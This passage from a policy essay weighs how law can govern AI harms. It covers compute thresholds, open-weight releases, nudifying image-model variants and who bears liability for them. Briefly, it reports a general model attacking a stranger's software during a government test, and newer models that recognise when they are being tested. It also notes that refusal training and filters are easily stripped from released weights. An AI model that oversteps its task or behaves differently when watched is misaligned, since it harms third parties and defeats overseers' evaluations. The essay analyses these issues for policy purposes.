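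Because nobody can measure capability in general, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations, such as additions and multiplications. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 operations.

### What each kind of rule misses

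Purpose and computing power are both proxies for harm. Legislators use them because they can check them before the harm happens.

Computing power has advantages as a proxy because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins and can't change the figure by describing the system differently. The threshold also covers dangers nobody intended, such as a general model attacking a stranger's software project during a British government test. A capability-based rule at least requires someone to look for such behaviour.

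But a fixed threshold can go out of date as companies find better ways to train models. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. It would then fall below the European threshold while being just as capable. Legislators can lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more ordinary models from small companies.

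Computing power is a useless proxy for the harm done by fake nudes, because an image model can seriously harm the people it depicts while using far less computing power than a frontier model. Stable Diffusion, a general image model, is behind many nudifying sites. Its developers reported that an early version took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Even if every chip had run at its full rated speed, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, or a sixtieth of the European threshold.

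Testing what a model can do would avoid the guesswork about computing power, but ability is also only a proxy. When B's maker adds a filter, the number of abusive images falls by 90%, but the underlying model can still draw a naked body equally well. Tests also come late, after the company has paid for the training, and good behaviour in a test is less reassuring because some newer models produce text that identifies the test as a test.

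The safeguards part of the European ban addresses the harm more directly. An inspector can give system B photographs of consenting volunteers, ask it to produce nude versions, and count how often it complies. Neither B's purpose nor its training cost affects the count. But legislators have to name the harm first. They could do this for fake nudes because victims had been describing them for years, but they can't write a similar clause for a harm nobody has thought of.

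How accurate a proxy needs to be also depends on the consequences of an error. A company whose harmless model is wrongly included by a threshold of 10^25 operations has to pay for some tests and paperwork, but a programmer may go to prison if a criminal court wrongly decides that their program is for undressing people. So it is reasonable to use a crude number to decide which companies must test their models, and to require much better evidence before punishing anyone for what a system does.

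## Open-weight releases and purposes added later

An inspector can test generator B's safeguards because everyone who uses B has to go through its maker. If the maker publishes B's weights, people can run B themselves without the filters, and some will retrain it for purposes the maker never intended.

### What a maker gives up

A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a company that publishes a model permanently loses these options once other people have copies. Training the model to refuse harmful requests may leave some protection in the weights, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

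*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image models from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered sexual pictures out of its training data and suspended suspicious accounts. Users still generated some sexual images with it, but the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it to make fake nudes of particular people on a large scale. Four months later, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. People who downloaded it could ignore the terms and run it without the filter, and modified versions became common tools for making fake nudes.

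Publishing also makes mistakes hard to undo. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web. A researcher reported in December 2023 that the dataset contained child sexual abuse material, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. People still commonly use models trained on the original.

### From a general model to one woman's picture

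Suppose a man wants fake nudes of a woman he follows on Instagram. Stability AI published a general image model. Someone else, the modifier, trained a copy of it on photographs of her so that it draws her reliably. The man downloads this variant from Civitai, a website where people share image models. Real cases come close to this. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found a variant on Civitai that depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

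| Link | Harmful purpose | What they could foresee | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | That some people would adapt the model for abuse, but not who or against whom | Filter the training data and test the model before release |
| Modifier | Usually, but not always | That strangers would make sexual images of this woman | Not make the variant, or not share it |
| Host | Not necessarily | Whatever the variant's name, tags and complaints reveal | Remove the variant and ban the uploader |
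| User | Yes | The harm to her | Not make the images |

The modifier's purpose is the least certain. If he calls the variant a nude generator, he has turned a general system into a purpose-built one, and Stability AI's aims don't determine what the variant is for. But he may collect likenesses of actresses as a hobby, or want them for parody. In that case only the user has a sexual purpose, although the modifier could easily have foreseen it.

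Civitai hosts files and also runs a bounty system, in which users offer payment for particular kinds of AI-generated media, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). A host that runs such a system acts partly as a broker, because it helps customers find people who will do the work. That doesn't prove the host wants abuse, but it weakens the defence that it only stores what people upload.

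### How many variants there are

Hawkins and his colleagues at Oxford counted 34,439 model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai between November 2022 and December 2024. People had downloaded them 14,908,183 times, an average of about 430 times each.

The variants depict real people, but nobody knows how many are for making fake nudes. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose, and a variant could stay up if its sample pictures weren't sexual. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. Download counts don't show how many pictures were made, since someone may download a variant and never use it, or make thousands of images with it.

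They also examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants depicted real people, compared with 29% of the variants of Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Of the roughly 2,000 variants that depicted real people, 96% depicted women.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. If all of the 34,439 variants were still on Civitai at the time of the ban, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. The ban probably made many of the others harder to get, but it didn't affect copies people already had.

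The supply is still large. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for terms often associated with fake nudes and child abuse images and found more than 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai. They caution that a matching name doesn't prove what a model is for.

### Filtering before release

A developer can't correct a model after publishing it, so the best evidence about the developer's responsibility concerns what it can do before release. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion releases are something like an experiment. The company trained the 1.x versions on largely unfiltered data, removed adult content before training version 2.0 in November 2022, and seems to have gone back to using adult content for SDXL in July 2023. The table gives Kamachee and colleagues' counts of sexual variants on Civitai, along with the numbers of other variants, calculated from their ratios.

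| Version | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per other variant | Other variants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The number of sexual variants fell from 37,075 to 186, but the number of other variants fell by almost as large a proportion because version 2.x was unpopular. Some users said they abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images, and others complained that it was bad at celebrities and artists' styles. The ratio of sexual variants to other variants is therefore the fairer measure, and it fell by about 60%.

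Even that shows only that people made less sexual material with the filtered model. They may not have made less overall, because the 1.x versions were still available. Filtering protects people best when no equally good unfiltered model is already available, as might be true of the first model to make convincing video.

### A decision the developer makes once

Suppose B's maker has installed its safeguards and is now considering publishing the weights. It expects people to make 9,000 abusive images a year with downloaded copies, 6,000 of which they would otherwise have made with another open-weight model, so the release would add 3,000 a year. If a fault in the hosted service added 3,000 a year, the maker could fix it within a month, after about 250 images. It can't fix the downloaded copies, so they would add 12,000 images over four years. If filtering the training data would prevent 80%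 of these, the maker could prevent 9,600 images, but only by filtering before it publishes the weights.

Under the doctrine of double effect, the maker doesn't intend any of this harm, so the decision to release depends on proportionality and on the duty to minimise harm. Because the maker can't recall released weights, it has to count the harm for as long as people use the copies, and do nearly all of its minimising before release.

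AISI points out that people can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that a company will change or discontinue it. Someone can edit family photographs at home, for example, without sending them to anyone. Researchers can study the parameters directly, which some safety work requires. Releasing weights also benefits developers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines and help Moonshot compete with American companies.

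Hardly any of these benefits depend on B's ability to draw naked people, so they are good reasons for publishing B but not for publishing it unfiltered. Filtering would make B less useful to medical illustrators and artists who draw nudes, though B's maker could still serve them through its hosted version, with checks.

The harms of hacking ability are harder to separate from its benefits, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop many more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital needs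 longer.

A developer can reduce its uncertainty by releasing a model in stages. It could run the model as a service for some months, see how people misuse it, and publish the weights only after dealing with what it finds. Kamachee and colleagues recommend this for companies that can afford it, but note that it would burden small developers and academics more.

The regretful seller decides every month to keep selling, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. It does make a new decision with each new version, and by then it knows what people did with the last one. Stability AI had much less excuse for being surprised by how people used its model when it released a new version in July 2023 than when it released the first in August 2022.

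### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. In the example above, people make 9,000 abusive images a year with the downloaded copies, but they would have made 6,000 anyway, so the release adds 3,000. A regulator deciding whether to stop a release should use the 3,000.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that safeguards on new models are pointless once any unfiltered model is available, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They rely partly on evidence from piracy. One study they cite concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find the pirated copies. They add that many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, so small obstacles may stop a good number of them.

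The comparison with piracy is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative. He may give up or search harder. The size of the effect on fake nudes is unknown.

Marginal risk is also a poor measure of blame. Suppose five companies publish equally good unfiltered models on the same day, and people use them to make 10,000 abusive images. Each company can truthfully say that if it alone had not published, people would have used the other four models and the total would hardly have changed. If that were a complete excuse, no company would bear any responsibility for the images.

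A similar problem arises over time, because each release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer makes its assessment. If every release adds 5% to the harm people can do, each one looks minor, but 15 of them more than double the total.

### What the lag implies

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, and researchers measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first did as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

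Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

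An open-weight model that matches a closed model from three months earlier can still let criminals do things they couldn't do before, because the closed model had safeguards and its maker could ban people. For someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI would turn away, a release should be compared with the best model already available for download. On that basis, the first open-weight model to reach a new level adds the most risk. Ergo came out 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored 323 to Kimi's 337 on Raschka's measure, so it probably gave such people little they didn't already have, unless it was better at some particular task.

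The lag between closed and open-weight models also gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a hospital group needs 120 days to find and fix the flaws in its systems with the help of a closed model. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model after six months, the hospitals finish about 60 days ahead. If the lag in hacking ability fell to 93 days, the hospitals would be exposed for nearly four weeks. This assumes they start the day the closed model is released and have access to it, which many won't.

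A model can do serious damage without being at the frontier. Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is less alarmed. He had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability caused wide concern in April 2026, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but thought they would look like existing trouble speeding up. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month or so after the release of GLM-5.3, which he considers about as capable. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous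 about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He is right that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but a month or so with little apparent change is weak evidence that a release nobody can reverse is safe.

These lags come from tests of language models, so none of them applies to fake nudes. People have been able to download capable image models since 2022.

### Downloadable models under European and British law

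The safeguards part of the European ban applies only if a system can produce the prohibited images "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer that publishes an image model with a separate filter probably can't rely on it, because running the model without the filter is hardly a significant modification. The European Union's recital lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Only data cleaning and refusal training are built into the weights, and data cleaning is likely to last longer.

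The regulation doesn't define "significant". Training a variant takes some technical work, but using someone else's may take only a download. If authorities consider the modifier's work, a well-filtered base model should fall outside the ban. If they consider the user's effort, a developer could be responsible for any model with popular abusive variants, however carefully it filtered the data. Considering the modifier's work seems better, because the text concerns what the system's own design and training make possible.

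When people get around the safeguards, the developer must also take reasonable corrective measures. The recital says that what is reasonable depends on the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A developer therefore doesn't have to recall copies it can't reach, though it could publish a safer version or ask hosts to remove abusive variants. The recital mentions release strategy only in connection with correction. Relaxing the duty of prevention as well would be perverse, because a developer could then escape both duties by giving up control.

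For high-risk systems, the AI Act also sets out who becomes the provider after a change. If a software firm turns a general language model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of that tool and takes on the main duties. The original developer must still help by supplying information, unless it clearly ruled out that use. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat whoever modifies a model as a new provider if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. A variant of a model such as Stable Diffusion that took one hour to train would fall far below that threshold.

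Someone who modifies an open-weight model can still break the ban on nudifying tools, which applies to anyone who places such a system on the market. But the AI Act defines placing on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so the ban may not cover a hobbyist who uploads a variant for fun. Weights alone may also not count as a "system", because under the Act's recitals a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become one.

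British law is much clearer about the modifier. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers anyone who "makes or adapts" a generator. A generator need only help someone create the images, so a small file that works only with a larger model can qualify. Someone who adapts a model only for their own use commits the offence unless they can prove one of the defences.

The developer of the general model is probably not liable, for the same reason as B's maker. If it did need the defence of having taken all reasonable steps, it would have to have taken nearly all of them before release. If Hugging Face knowingly left such a variant up for five months today, it would probably lose the Act's protection for hosts.

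### Who should answer for the variants

The case for holding the first developer responsible starts with the number of people who upload variants. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 accounts that had uploaded celebrity variants to Civitai. About half had uploaded only one, so banning the busiest accounts would leave most uploaders untouched. The variants they examined closely came from two model families. A woman who finds fake nudes of herself may never learn who trained the variant, but she can find out who published the model behind it. That developer chose the training data, gained from the model's popularity, and, in deciding to release it, had the last chance to reduce the harm for everybody at once. The law could require reasonable precautions rather than perfect ones. A 2025 Arkansas law does roughly this by letting the state's attorney general sue a developer if its image technology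 lacked reasonable safeguards and someone used it to make deepfakes.

The case for holding only the modifier responsible is that he supplied the harmful purpose. He chose a particular woman, collected her photographs and trained a model on them, and nobody at Stability AI knew she existed. With enough retraining, a modifier can make even a filtered model produce sexual images, so a developer can never guarantee its model will stay harmless. If developers had to pay for whatever strangers did with their models, for as long as copies lasted, no university or small company could afford to publish one. A few large companies would then decide what everyone else may run, and people who had done nothing wrong would lose the privacy and independence that open weights give them.

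The example of the modifier is a strong argument against unlimited liability for developers, but it doesn't excuse a developer that skipped precautions it could reasonably have taken. The modifier is fully to blame for targeting the woman, whether or not the developer was careless, because blame isn't a fixed amount that the two have to share.

The developer's share of responsibility should depend mainly on how much work it left for the modifier. If the published model could already produce convincing nudes and the modifier only added a face, the developer supplied most of the harmful ability. If the developer had filtered the training data thoroughly and the modifier had to train that ability back in, the modifier supplied most of it. A developer can find out which case applies by retraining its own model for abuse in a controlled test before publishing it. Kamachee and colleagues looked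 for such tests in the technical reports on ten popular open-weight video models and found none.
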